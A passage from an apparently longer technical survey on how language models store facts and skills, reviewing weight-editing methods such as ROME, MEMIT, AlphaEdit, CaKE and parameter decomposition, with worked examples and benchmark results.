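In a later version of the test, Garcia and colleagues changed 10% of the facts. Swapping the MLP scored 0.999 on a measure that combines new answers, rephrased questions and untouched facts, while AlphaEdit, the best of the methods that adjust existing weights, scored 0.550. *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, by Dugan, Garcia and colleagues, explains that the MLPs in the original demonstration came from gradient training. Garcia and colleagues repeated the test with MLPs built by their own recipe and scored above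 0.98.

The comparison gives swapping an advantage, because the experimenters had a complete list of the facts and an MLP that only stored those facts. Nobody has such a list for a commercial language model, and its MLP layers also perform calculations. The test shows that a model can keep its facts in a replaceable part if its designers plan for this from the start.

### Putting the facts in the embeddings

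All these recipes treat the subject's vector as an arbitrary label and put the facts in the weights that process it. If training can also adjust the vectors, they can contain the facts, as in the small models in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*. The paper's theoretical construction divides each subject's vector into one block per relation, and each block holds the vector for that relation's answer. For a question about occupation, for example, the MLP can push the numbers in every block except the one for occupation below zero, and the nonlinear function then turns them into zeros.

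For $N$ subjects and $R$ relations, the vectors need a number of dimensions proportional to $R \log N$. In the experiments, small transformers learned random facts about 4,096 subjects. With 16 relations, networks with trainable subject vectors recalled every fact with 128 dimensions, while networks with fixed random vectors needed 512.

Storing 65,536 random facts of this kind still takes about 690,000 bits. A table of 4,096 vectors with 128 numbers each has 524,288 entries, so if it holds all the facts, each entry holds about 1.3 bits. This is within the range other researchers have measured.

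The theory also predicts that if the vectors are too short, the blocks overlap and the MLP often makes a particular error, returning the right subject's answer to a different question. In networks with 24 to 48 dimensions, 78–84% of errors were of this kind, compared with 0.37% expected by chance. At about the same accuracy, the share was 84% with trainable vectors and 39% with fixed ones.

Questions that combine facts, such as "Who is the mother of the wife of $x$?", are harder for this design. For the model to answer in a single pass, either the subject's vector has to hold every two-step answer (256 of them with 16 relations), or the MLP has to store the facts after all. If the model writes the wife's name first, it can then look up her vector, and one-step blocks are enough.

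The geometric account is harder to apply to language models because their early layers first have to assemble a vector for any name that spans several tokens, such as Michael Jordan. The account could explain how later layers then select his sport, but the random facts would still be stored in the early MLP layers that the Google DeepMind team could not interpret.

### Does training find a scheme like these?

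A construction proves that a comprehensible scheme exists, but not that training finds one. The shared $F \log F$ growth rate is weak evidence that it does, because any store near the information limit will have the same rate.

A theorem by Garcia and colleagues seems to offer more. Take any MLP and a sufficiently varied set of inputs $x_i$ with outputs $y_i$. The MLP's output for any input $z$ is exactly

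$$\frac{1}{F}\sum_{i=1}^{F} y_i\, K(x_i, z),$$

where $K$ measures how similarly the neurons respond to two inputs, after a correction for patterns of activity they share. This has the form of an associative memory. But it holds for every MLP, including one that adds numbers on a clock, so it can't distinguish a store of facts from a skill. It restates what the MLP does in terms of examples without explaining how training chose the neurons.

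Other results connect the designs to training more directly. Nichani and colleagues show that one step of gradient descent on a simple objective produces the linear memory $W$. Dugan and colleagues found that a measure of how tightly the answer vectors are packed accounted for over 97% of the variation in the size that both constructed and trained MLPs needed. But trained MLPs store the same facts in a fraction of the weights that the best design needs, and the designs don't explain how.

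The geometric account is best supported in trained networks, because it correctly predicted both their structure and their errors. In pretrained language models, the evidence is only correlational. Simple linear readouts of a subject's vector ranked the right answer first for 53–55% of known facts in three models, compared with 14–18% for always guessing the most common answer. The readouts worked best about three quarters of the way through the layers.

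Errors in pretrained models could provide a further test, but they would need careful interpretation. When asked which country the Colosseum is in, Pythia ranks "Rome" above most other wrong answers, which looks like a right subject paired with a wrong relation. The subject heads that Chughtai and colleagues found would produce the same mistake whether or not the facts were arranged in overlapping blocks.

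## What happens when a single fact is edited?

Researchers can also write a fact into a trained model by treating one of its weight matrices as an associative memory and changing a single entry. The best-known method is *Rank-One Model Editing* (ROME), which Meng, Bau and colleagues developed in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). They first looked for the layers that supply a fact, then changed the weights of one of them.

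### Tracing a fact to a layer

To find the layers, Meng and colleagues used *causal tracing*, a form of activation patching with three runs. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", the runs are:

1. **Clean.** The model answers "Seattle", and the researchers record its internal vectors.
2. **Corrupted.** They add random noise to the input vectors for "The Space Needle", so the model will probably answer wrongly.
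3. **Restored.** They keep the noise but put back one clean vector, at one token and one layer.

The *tracing effect* of that vector is how much the probability of "Seattle" rises between the second run and the third.

Across 1,000 facts in the 48-layer version of GPT-2, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single vector at the subject's last token, in layer 15, recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and restoring attention outputs only 1.6. This agrees with the three-step account of recall, in which MLP layers fill in the subject's attributes before attention reads them. Meng and colleagues also conjectured that any middle MLP layer could store any fact, and tested this by trying to write facts into one layer.

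### Writing one entry

ROME changes only the second matrix of an MLP layer, $W_{out}$, which turns the neurons' activity into the layer's output. In this method, a key is the whole pattern of activity across the neurons, not one neuron's incoming weights. The edit has three steps:

1. Find the key $k$ by recording the neurons' activity at the subject's last token, averaged over 50 random openings placed before the subject.
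2. Find the value $v$, an output vector that makes the model give the new answer. Gradient descent searches for it, with a penalty for changing how the model completes "The Space Needle is a".
3. Insert the pair. Writing $W$ for the old matrix and treating vectors as columns, the new matrix is

$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k)^\top, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v - Wk}{(C^{-1}k)^\top k}.$$

The matrix $C$, which Meng and colleagues estimated from Wikipedia text, is a sum of $kk^\top$ over many keys. Of all the matrices that turn $k$ into exactly $v$, the edited matrix changes the outputs for those ordinary keys the least.

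For example, let $W$ and $C$ both be the identity matrix, with $k = (1, 0)$ and $v = (0, 2)$. The old output is $Wk = (1, 0)$, so $\Lambda = (-1, 2)$ and

$$\hat W = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}-1&0\\2&0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\2&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

| Key | Match with $k$ | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the edited subject | 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 2) |
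| (0, 1), an unrelated subject | 0 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (0.6, 0.8), a similar subject | 0.6 | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 2) |

The edit changes each key's output by $\Lambda$, scaled by how well the key matches $k$. The similar subject's output changes by 60% of $\Lambda$, or (−0.6, 1.2), which in this case happens to move it all the way to the new value. If the first key stands for the Space Needle and the third for another landmark in Seattle, moving the Space Needle to Paris moves the other landmark there too. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) similarly attributes side effects mainly to correlations between the model's internal representations.

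The matrix $C$ limits this spillover for common keys. Suppose that $k = (1, 1)$ and that ordinary text uses the second number much more than the first, so that $C$ has 1 and 9 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The common key (0, 1) then receives 10% of the change, and the rarer key (1, 0) receives 90%. Each would receive 50% if $C$ were the identity. $C$ measures the same thing as the matrix $A$ in K-FAC, so ROME also tends to write along input patterns that look flat on average.

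Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a set of about 22,000 false facts they compiled. The first two columns of the table show how often the model preferred the new answer to the old one. The last column shows how often it still preferred the right answer for similar subjects.

| GPT-2, 48 layers | Original wording | Rephrased | Similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
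| Ordinary training on one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Same, with a limit on weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| Editing knowledge neurons | 28.7% | 28.0% | 72.9% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

ROME was the only method that did well on both generality (the edit carries over to other prompts) and locality (other facts stay the same). After an edit that made Pierre Curie's field medicine, the model wrote that he had invented the first vaccine, but it didn't describe the physicist Robert Millikan as a doctor. The scoring is lenient, though, because an edit succeeds whenever the new answer is more probable than the old one, even if the model would give a third answer. The edits were also weaker on rephrased prompts, where the new answer was on average 63 percentage points more probable than the old one, compared with 98 on the original wording.

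### The best layer to edit may not hold the fact

Meng and colleagues found that edits worked best in roughly the layers that causal tracing had identified, and took this as confirmation that those layers store facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether this match held for individual facts. They took 652 facts that GPT-J could state correctly, edited each one at several layers, and compared how well each edit worked with the tracing effect at the same layer.

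If an edit works by overwriting a stored fact, it should work best where that fact has a large tracing effect. At layer 6, the usual choice for ROME in GPT-J, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13). At most other layers it was close to zero. Hase and colleagues then measured how much of the variation in ROME's success each factor could explain:

| Factor | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
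| Choice of layer | 94.7% |
| Both | 94.8% |

These figures may exaggerate the contrast. ROME achieved more than 96% of the possible increase in probability at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, so tracing had little variation between those layers to explain. But they also tried 16 combinations of editing method and task, with tasks that included erasing a fact and strengthening one. Across these combinations, the choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variation on average, and adding the tracing effect still explained at most 3.2 percentage points more.

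Both sets of results can be right. Meng and colleagues chose layers by averaging tracing effects over many facts, but the effect for an individual fact often peaked elsewhere, such as in layers 1–3 or 16–20 of GPT-J. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so a strong enough addition at layer 6 can outweigh what other layers contribute. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact but only some do. The alternative retrieval paths that Hochman and colleagues found make this more plausible.

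Causal tracing shows where information about a fact normally flows, whereas editing shows where new information can be added, so a successful edit to a layer is poor evidence that the layer held the original fact. Tracing still helped identify which token to edit, since ROME works best at the subject's last token.

### From one edit to thousands

ROME edits one fact at a time, and applying it repeatedly can ruin a model. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, made 10,000 edits to GPT-J using real facts from a question-answering dataset. They compared ROME with a new method, MEMIT, which makes all the edits together:

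| GPT-J, accuracy after 10,000 edits | Edited facts | Rephrased | Unrelated facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 26.4% | 25.8% | 27.0% |
| ROME | 21.0% | 19.6% | 0.9% |
| MEMIT | 96.7% | 89.7% | 26.6% |

The spillover in the worked example helps explain ROME's collapse. Suppose unrelated keys match each other by about 0.01, as often negatively as positively. One edit then changes the output for an unrelated key by only about 0.01 of a full edit. As with noise in the designed memories, $N$ such changes add up to about $0.01\sqrt N$, which is 0.1 of a full edit after 100 edits and equal to a full edit after 10,000. Real keys are not random, and many are more alike than this, so damage can come sooner.

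MEMIT makes smaller changes to more matrices. In GPT-J, it edits layers 3 to 8. For each fact, it first finds a vector for the subject's last token after layer 8 that would make the model give the new answer. The change to layer 3 closes about a sixth of the gap between the current vector and this one. Because that change affects later layers, MEMIT then recalculates the keys. It closes a fifth of the remaining gap at layer 4, a quarter at layer 5, and so on, so each layer contributes a roughly equal share.

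MEMIT also relaxes the requirement that every new key produce exactly its new value. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) identifies this as the main difference between the two methods' objectives. MEMIT minimises the total squared error over old and new associations, so it can balance the errors when thousands of associations share the same weights and cannot all be fitted exactly.

A developer would probably make corrections as they came up instead of saving 10,000 for one batch. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) tested this approach by using MEMIT to edit GPT-J one fact at a time, with a sample of 2,000 facts. The score on neighbouring facts declined continuously. The model also forgot earlier edits, though it forgot almost three times as many with ROME. Single edits that destabilised the model were also a greater problem with ROME.

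AlphaEdit tries to prevent the damage with geometry. As Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) explain in *Addressing the Reasoning Gap*, it projects each change onto the *null space* of the keys it should preserve, meaning the directions at right angles to all of them. If $K_0$ holds those keys and $P$ is the projection, then $PK_0 = 0$, and so

$$(W + \Delta P)K_0 = WK_0.$$

In the worked example, suppose the edit must not affect the similar key, (0.6, 0.8). It may then respond only to the direction (0.8, −0.6), which the edited key matches by 0.8. Scaling $\Lambda$ up to (−1.25, 2.5) still maps (1, 0) to (0, 2), and the output for (0.6, 0.8) no longer changes. But the unrelated key (0, 1), which the original edit did not affect, is now mapped to (0.75, −0.5). The projection protects only the keys on its list and anything close to a combination of them. A real layer has thousands of dimensions,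 so it can protect many more keys, though each independent key on the list leaves fewer dimensions for the edit to use.

### Consequences that don't follow

Changing a fact in the world usually changes other facts. If Lionel Messi moves to a club in another country, the league he plays in changes, and probably his country of residence too. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, built a test of 5,000 edits to see whether models follow such changes through. They give the example of adding Nicholas Carminowe as a sibling of the musician Prince. The edited model should then pass six kinds of test:

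- It should infer that Prince is Carminowe's sibling.
- It should include Carminowe's profession when listing the professions of Prince's siblings.
- It should name Carminowe as a sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince.
- It should give the same answer for "Prince Roger Nelson".
- It should still list Prince's other sibling, Tyka Nelson.
- It should still name the same mother for Prince.

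Cohen and colleagues tried three editing methods on five models. The methods changed the target fact but did poorly on most of these tests. Larger models did better, and edits to well-known subjects led to more logical errors. Stating the new fact in the prompt, without changing the weights, gave the best results, although these also left plenty of room for improvement.

ROME's edits also work in only one direction. Meng and colleagues point out that "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits. The change takes effect when the input produces the key for "Space Needle", and the second sentence doesn't mention the Space Needle before the model has to predict it. Ordinary training can also teach a model a fact in only one direction.

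Edited models do much worse on questions that chain several facts together than on the individual facts. Yao, Fang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *CaKE* using MQuAKE, a set of questions that take two to four steps and depend on edited facts. After ROME edits, Llama3-8B answered 86.8% of the individual steps correctly but only 17.6% of the full questions. Some of this gap existed before the edits, when the model scored 79.0% on the steps and 27.0% on the full questions.

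Yao and colleagues trace the problem to the order of a model's computations. For the prompt "The official currency of the country where the Eiffel Tower is located is", early layers produce "France" at the end of the phrase about the Eiffel Tower. Middle layers carry "France" to the last token, where later layers retrieve the currency. When the researchers replaced "France" with "China" at the last token, the answer changed to match in 85% of cases in Llama and 97% in Qwen2.5-7B.

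An edit to an early layer can fail when the edited fact is the second step in answering a question. Suppose a developer has used ROME to change France's currency, and the model is asked for the currency of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. The model identifies France only after the edited layer has run, so the new weights never receive the key for France, and later layers supply the old currency. ROME did worse when the edited fact was the second step than when it was the first. WISE, which edits late layers, did worse when the edited fact was the first step.

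### Editing the route as well as the fact

Yao and colleagues propose CaKE, a method that trains the model to use the new fact at different depths. To teach the model that someone is a citizen of Japan, they first write plain statements of the fact, then add small invented puzzles. In one, three people wear different colours and the model has to give the citizenship of the person in green. In another, a book mentions Japan on page 6 and China on page 72, and the model has to say which page mentions the person's new country. The colours and page numbers are arbitrary, so the puzzles don't give away the test answers. Training adjusts all layers through LoRA, which adds a small trainable correction to each weight matrix it is applied to.

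| Llama3-8B on MQuAKE | Single steps | Full questions |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 86.8% | 17.6% |
| MEMIT | 76.3% | 11.5% |
| AlphaEdit | 66.1% | 10.1% |
| LoRA on the plain facts | 66.0% | 27.6% |
| CaKE | 90.6% | 57.3% |

AlphaEdit's low score is expected because protecting old keys doesn't help send a new fact into later steps. CaKE also largely preserved the models' other abilities, but ROME lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score on school mathematics from 82.3% to 72.2%, so editing facts can damage a skill.

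In a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama, LoRA training on the plain facts reached 53.2% and CaKE reached 65.4%. The special puzzles therefore added less in the larger model.

MCircKE, a method from Zhao and colleagues, directly estimates which connections in a model matter when it answers a question that chains the relevant facts together. It does this by applying EAP-IG to that question and a matching question about someone else. In a 36-layer version of GPT-2, it keeps the top 4,000 connections and trains only the weight matrices that belong to them. Accuracy on the full MQuAKE questions was 50.4%, compared with 35.0% for CaKE, 15.0% for ROME and 8.5% for AlphaEdit. On GPT-J, MCircKE led CaKE by only three percentage points (59.3% to 56.3%).

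Zhao and colleagues also varied which parts of the smaller model they trained, using 1,000 edits:

| Parts trained | Single facts | Full questions |
|---|---|---|
| All | 61.4% | 39.3% |
| MLP layers only | 58.9% | 26.0% |
| Random connections, same number | 26.4% | 15.1% |
| MCircKE's circuit | 73.2% | 67.7% |

On single facts, training only the MLP layers worked almost as well as training the whole model, but it did much worse on the full questions. Attention therefore seems to matter more for using a new fact than for repeating it.

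There are two reasons to be cautious about these gains. First, MCircKE begins its search for a circuit with a chained question built from the same facts as the test, whereas a developer correcting a fact can't list every question the correction might affect. Second, Zhao and colleagues tested only single edits, and they leave open whether thousands of edits would interfere with one another in shared attention heads.

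The third reason is that results for the same methods vary greatly between papers. On one version of MQuAKE, Yao and colleagues report 63.1% for CaKE and 8.8% for ROME with Qwen2.5-7B, but Zhao and colleagues report 35.4% for CaKE and 39.0% for ROME. Yao and colleagues used the version trained to follow instructions, and the two groups may also have differed in their prompts or settings. Until someone explains the difference, the size of CaKE's advantage is uncertain.

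### Tests closer to ordinary use

Even the high scores on single facts depend partly on how researchers measure them. Many evaluations use *teacher forcing*, which *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) describes as placing the correct answer after the question and having the model predict all of its tokens in one pass. If the new answer is "United Kingdom" and the model would have begun with "France", it gets the first token wrong, but it is then given "United" and easily predicts "Kingdom". In ordinary use, the model continues from its own output, so an early mistake leads to others.

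*The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) compared teacher forcing with ordinary generation, keeping the rest of the test the same. Every editing method scored lower when the model had to generate its own answer, and the weaker methods lost the most. Testing with teacher forcing can therefore overstate how well the methods work and understate the differences between them.

The usual tests also lack cases where the new answer would be wrong. If an edit makes Korean the official language of Japan, the model should not complete "The official language of Japan is not" with "Korean". An edit that only ties "Korean" to "Japan" would pass the standard tests and fail this one. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) introduced tests with negation and fact-checking, and found that even leading methods often succeed through such shortcuts. It compares current editing to an adversarial attack, which forces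 a particular output without changing what the model understands. That comparison seems fair for edits that fail under negation, but ROME's results on similar subjects and rephrased prompts show that edits can do more than make the model produce the new word everywhere.

Edited models may do better on these questions when they write out intermediate steps, as many current models do. In the MQuAKE experiments, models had to give the final answer immediately. Once a model has written an intermediate answer such as "France", the name is in the text and passes through the early layers, where a ROME edit can take effect. Yao and colleagues expect written steps to make such questions easier for this reason, though they note that models still make inconsistent steps.

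### Does the old fact stay in place?

For the edited key, an edit replaces the old output of the edited matrix, although this record could suggest that it leaves the old fact in place and adds a stronger one. The term $v - Wk$ subtracts the old output and adds the new one, which is why the first number in the worked example falls from 1 to 0.

The description is more accurate for the rest of the model, because ROME leaves every other matrix unchanged, including any that also supply the old answer. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) writes the edited matrix as the original plus a rank-one matrix, so in principle anyone who can work out what ROME added can subtract it to recover the original. Edits also succeed in layers where tracing finds little of the fact, which suggests that they often outweigh the old information instead of replacing it.

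Wrong answers to chained questions are less clear evidence that the old fact survived. After an edit changed the baseball player Eddie Mathews's citizenship from the United States to the United Kingdom, the model should have named London as the capital of his country. Yao and colleagues give "Washington D.C." as an example of the usual failure, and that answer does suggest that the old fact survived. But in their case study, the model answered "Moscow" after editing with MEMIT and "Birmingham" after editing with AlphaEdit. An edit can therefore disrupt chained reasoning without bringing back the old fact, so counting how often the old answer returns would be more informative than counting errors.

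The edits do support part of the three-step account of recall. When Yao and colleagues used MEMIT to make Korean the official language of Japan, the new answer became more prominent gradually through the middle and later layers, much as "Japanese" did in the original model. The later layers could apparently use the vector MEMIT wrote into the MLP layers as they would use a learned one. This shows that the MLP layers can hold a usable fact, but not that the model stores it only there.

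A model also seems to store what a person would call one fact as several associations. There may be one from the landmark to the city and another from the city to the landmark, and a lookup early in the network may use different weights from a later one. This makes a clean division between facts and skills harder to use in practice. A developer can change the answer to a direct question by editing a few MLP matrices, but may also need to change the attention heads that carry facts from one step to the next to get the model to reason with the new answer.

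## What happens when a skill's circuit is edited directly?

ROME changes a fact using a key for the subject and a value for the new answer. A skill has no single subject to supply the key, so to change how a model handles negation or German sentences, a researcher has to find the weights or activations that carry out the procedure and change them in a way that works for every case.

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to edit circuits directly in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. They used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that rewrite a model's activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, and built circuits from these directions instead of from whole heads and neurons. In one test, a classifier had to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. It had learned to rely on gender because every professor in its training data was a man and every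 nurse was a woman. The researchers looked through the directions in its circuit and switched off the ones related to gender, and the classifier then relied more on profession. This edit blocks activations while the model runs and doesn't change the weights.

### Weights as a sum of small parts

Researchers at Goodfire and elsewhere have since tried editing the weights themselves. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, introduce a method called adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD, which rewrites each weight matrix as a sum of parts:

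$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^\top.$$

The parts have the same form as the pieces in the curvature edit by Merullo and colleagues. Each has a *read direction* $v_c$, the pattern it responds to, and a *write direction* $u_c$, the pattern it adds. VPD learns these directions by training instead of taking them from average statistics. It can also use more parts than the matrix has rows or columns, which lets it separate computations in superposition.

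The training favours parts that the model rarely needs. For every token, a second network gives each part a score $g$ between 0 (unnecessary) and 1 (necessary). The procedure then sets the part's strength somewhere between $g$ and 1 and penalises any change in the model's predictions. A part that scores 1 therefore stays at full strength, and lower scores allow lower strengths, down to zero. The procedure picks some strengths at random and others with an *adversary*, a search for the permitted strengths that change the predictions most.

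The adversary catches mistakes that simple ablation would miss. If one part raises the score of "her" by 3 and another lowers it by 3, removing both changes nothing, so they look unnecessary. But removing only the first lowers the score by 3, so VPD has to treat both as necessary. The adversary also rules out a decomposition with a separate part for each training example. Such a decomposition would reproduce the model's answers like a lookup table without showing how the model computes them.

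Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights. About 10,000 parts remained in use after training, and the model needed 205 of them per token on average. Running only the necessary parts raised the model's loss from 2.71 to between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the cutoff. The original model's loss was in that range 8–12% of the way through its own training, so the parts leave out a good deal of what the model learned.

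Removing the unnecessary parts is safe only up to a point. When they were removed at random strengths, the loss was 2.84. But an adversary that searched for long enough could change the model's predictions drastically. The average KL divergence, a standard measure of how much the predictions differed from the originals, was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 25.3 after 160.

### Rewriting one part to change emoticons

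Bushnaq and colleagues used the decomposition to try to make the model complete every emoticon as a surprised face, such as ":o". They couldn't simply link ":" to "o", because colons have many other uses. In the third layer's MLP, they found six parts that respond to the first character of an emoticon but respond weakly or not at all to the same character elsewhere. They chose one and replaced its write direction $u$ with a new one, $u_{new}$, that raises the score of "o":

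$$W' = W + (u_{new} - u)\,v^\top.$$

The part still responds in the same places because its read direction hasn't changed. ROME's edit has the same mathematical form, but ROME has to calculate a read direction from the subject's key. Here, the decomposition had already provided one that picks out a context.

The edit raised the probability of "o" as intended. The researchers also trained LoRA corrections to the same matrix. With only 10 training examples, LoRA disturbed the surrounding text less than the manual edit did, but disturbed other text more. With 947 examples, it disturbed both less than the manual edit. The manual edit may therefore be most useful when labelled examples are scarce. The researchers call their example cherry-picked, because they chose a behaviour with a few parts that are used for almost nothing else.

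### Removing German with one number

A Goodfire researcher later used the same decomposition to destroy the model's ability to predict German. The edit changes a single number, $m$, which sets the strength of one part in the last layer's attention:

$$W' = W + (m - 1)\,u v^\top.$$

Setting $m = 1$ leaves the model unchanged, $m = 0$ removes the part, and a negative $m$ reverses its effect. The researcher trained $m$ to make German predictions worse while keeping English predictions close to the originals. Negative values of $m$ gave the best results.

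| | One number | LoRA on every matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers adjusted | 1 | About 55,000 |
| German tokens needed | About 4 | 32 |
| Effect on French and Spanish | Very little | Usually severe |
| Effect on Italian | Harmful | Usually severe |

The second row shows how much German training text was needed to reduce German predictions to chance level while raising the loss on English by less than 0.1. A larger LoRA with about 221,000 adjustable numbers also needed 32 tokens. The effects on the other languages come from longer runs with 2,048 German tokens.

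The comparison favors the single-number edit in two ways. First, the decomposition had already processed a large body of text that included German, and the researcher chose which part to edit using a label based on examples of what activated it. The LoRAs had neither advantage. Second, the researcher mistakenly set the training procedure to protect only English, so it did not penalize the LoRAs for damaging French or Spanish. The LoRAs might have left those languages intact if the protected text had included them.

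Even so, the single-number edit spared French and Spanish without any instruction to do so. An earlier version had rescaled 16 parts and damaged all three other languages. Most of those parts had labels about foreign text in general, so the researcher used the labels to narrow the edit to the one part whose label mentioned only German. A later check suggested that this label was incomplete and that the part also responds to Italian, which would explain the remaining damage.

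The researcher also trained a LoRA on only the matrix that contained the German part. It still did a lot of damage to French, Spanish and Italian, so the choice of direction within the matrix mattered as well as the choice of matrix. This is what we'd expect if the directions claim is right, although the experiment separated languages from each other rather than facts from skills.

### Is predicting German a skill?

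Predicting German takes both facts and skills. A model has to memorise that the word for "table" is masculine and the word for "door" is feminine, because no general rule determines every noun's gender. But it can learn that verbs usually go at the end of subordinate clauses and apply that rule to sentences it has never seen. The experiment measured only the overall loss on German text, so it can't show how much of each the model lost.

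The edit may have affected something that German vocabulary and grammar both depend on. For example, the edited part may help carry a signal that the text is German, which later computations use to choose German words and grammar. Reversing that signal would then ruin the predictions while leaving the vocabulary and grammatical rules in the weights. Since the edit changed only one number, setting $m$ back to 1 would restore the predictions.

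The size of the loss also suggests that the edit disrupted the model rather than making it forget German. The loss on German text rose to about 10.83, the same as if the model gave all 50,277 tokens in its vocabulary equal probability. A model that had never seen German would probably do better, since it could still predict some punctuation, numbers and names. Reversing a signal can do more harm than removing it, as with the Obama neuron.

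Neither edit was compared with changes to randomly chosen parts. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) includes this control in its test of parameter decomposition. The test measures how much an edit changes its target features relative to other features, then divides that by the same measure for random edits. A ratio of 1 would mean that the chosen edits were no more selective than random ones.

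### A readable circuit can still be wrong

Before researchers can edit a skill, they have to know which parts it uses, and a circuit can look convincing while leaving out much of the computation. For the sentence "The princess lost her crown", the 67-million-weight model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". Bushnaq and colleagues searched for a small set of parts that could make the same prediction with the others switched off. They found six, which form two chains:

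- One chain carries the information that "princess" is female to the next token.
- The other responds to the verb "lost" and raises the scores of pronouns that could follow it.

This explanation is easy to understand, and the six parts also predict "her" after "The lady lost". On their own, they give "her" a probability of 0.895 in the original sentence, more than the full model does. But when the adversary could restore the other parts at any strength, the probability fell below 0.0005. The six parts can produce "her" but can't suppress other computations that favour different words. A search that included the adversary kept 150 parts, but the adversary could still lower the probability to 0.443.

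After "<u, v", the model gives the closing bracket ">" a probability of 0.547. Switching off a group of attention parts in the second layer of the full model lowers this to 0.015, so the group clearly matters. But when Bushnaq and colleagues removed the same group from an extracted circuit, with everything outside the circuit switched off, the probability stayed close to 1. A developer who relied on the circuit test might conclude that the group had nothing to do with closing brackets and damage this skill while editing another.

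Searches can also find circuits for behaviour that the model doesn't have. One researcher tested this in small transformers whose weights were mostly zero, to make circuits easier to read. The researcher looked for a circuit that would write "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's, a pattern that makes no sense in the sentences used. A circuit of about 30 units did this more than 95% of the time. The real task of choosing "he" or "she" took about 10 units.

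In another test, the model had to choose a pronoun for the first of two people in a sentence. The search used only sentences about one man and one woman, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the opposite of the second person's gender. On new sentences about two men or two women, the full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81, but many of the extracted circuits gave it almost none. Those circuits relied on a shortcut that the full model couldn't have been using.

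These results mainly cast doubt on circuits that researchers test by running them alone. A circuit that outperforms the full model, like the knowledge circuit for countries and languages, is especially suspect. Removing components from an otherwise intact model, as Nguyen and colleagues did with the deduction heads, gives more direct evidence that the model needs them, but it doesn't show that no other components are needed.

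### Editing one inference without disturbing another

Even an edit to the right circuit may damage another skill that uses the same connections. Lei, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Reforming the Mechanism*, studied this with logic problems in Qwen2.5-3B. They wanted to correct one *reasoning pattern*, such as inferring "not A" from "if A then B" and "not B", without affecting the others. The edit should also work on any subject, whether the problem is about mountains, medicine or meaningless letters.

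To find the circuit for a pattern, the researchers compared two questions about the same premises. One required an inference, while the other asked for the truth value of the first statement in the premises. They estimated how much each connection contributed to the right answer and kept the top 5%. They then trained the model on examples of one pattern and measured how much its accuracy changed on each of the others.

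The more two circuits overlapped, the more an edit to one pattern affected the other. The distance between two circuits correlated negatively with the size of the effect for all three distance measures tested. The correlation remained negative when the random seed, the number of edits or the sample of problems changed. The strength of the correlations appears only in plots.

Lei and colleagues call this the Circuit-Interference Law and describe interference as proportional to overlap, which is a stronger claim than their evidence supports, because a negative correlation doesn't establish proportionality. They also count any change in accuracy as interference, so an edit that improves another pattern counts the same as one that damages it equally. The overlap also might not cause the interference, since similar problems might have both similar circuits and similar responses to training.

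Their editing method, REdit, tries to separate the circuits before making the edit:

1. It describes each circuit as a list of numbers, one for each connection's estimated contribution.
2. It trains the model to make these lists more alike for problems with the same pattern and less alike for problems with different patterns. It does this in small batches, updating the model in a way intended to carry over to patterns outside the training set.
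3. During this training, it penalises changes to answers that were already right, and weakens the part of each update that would most directly affect performance on the current problem.
4. It then fine-tunes the reshaped model with LoRA on a single example of the pattern to be corrected.

In the table, generality is accuracy on other problems with the edited pattern, and locality is how well the model keeps its correct answers on other patterns. There are three possible answers, so guessing would score about 33%.

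| Qwen2.5-3B | Easy: generality | Easy: locality | Hard: generality | Hard: locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 60.7% | – | 45.1% | – |
| LoRA alone | 63.8% | 84.9% | 50.1% | 92.3% |
| ROME | 67.8% | 89.8% | 51.5% | 94.6% |
| AlphaEdit | 67.9% | 87.0% | 54.2% | 92.2% |
| REdit | 74.1% | 94.3% | 55.0% | 94.4% |

On easy problems, REdit scored about 10 percentage points higher than LoRA alone in generality and about 9 points higher in locality. On hard problems, it was barely ahead of AlphaEdit in generality and slightly behind ROME in locality. Results were similar in a smaller model, Gemma-3-1B. On easy problems there, REdit scored 70.8% for generality and 80.6% for locality, compared with 64.8% and 76.3% for LoRA alone.

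Some of REdit's advantage came from the extra training rather than from the edit. The reshaped model was more accurate even before the edit, especially on easy problems. Reshaping also uses the correct answers to many problems, while LoRA alone learned from one example at a time. However, when Lei and colleagues reshaped the model using only some of the patterns, edits to the remaining patterns still worked better than without reshaping. The method therefore does more than teach the model the answers to specific patterns.

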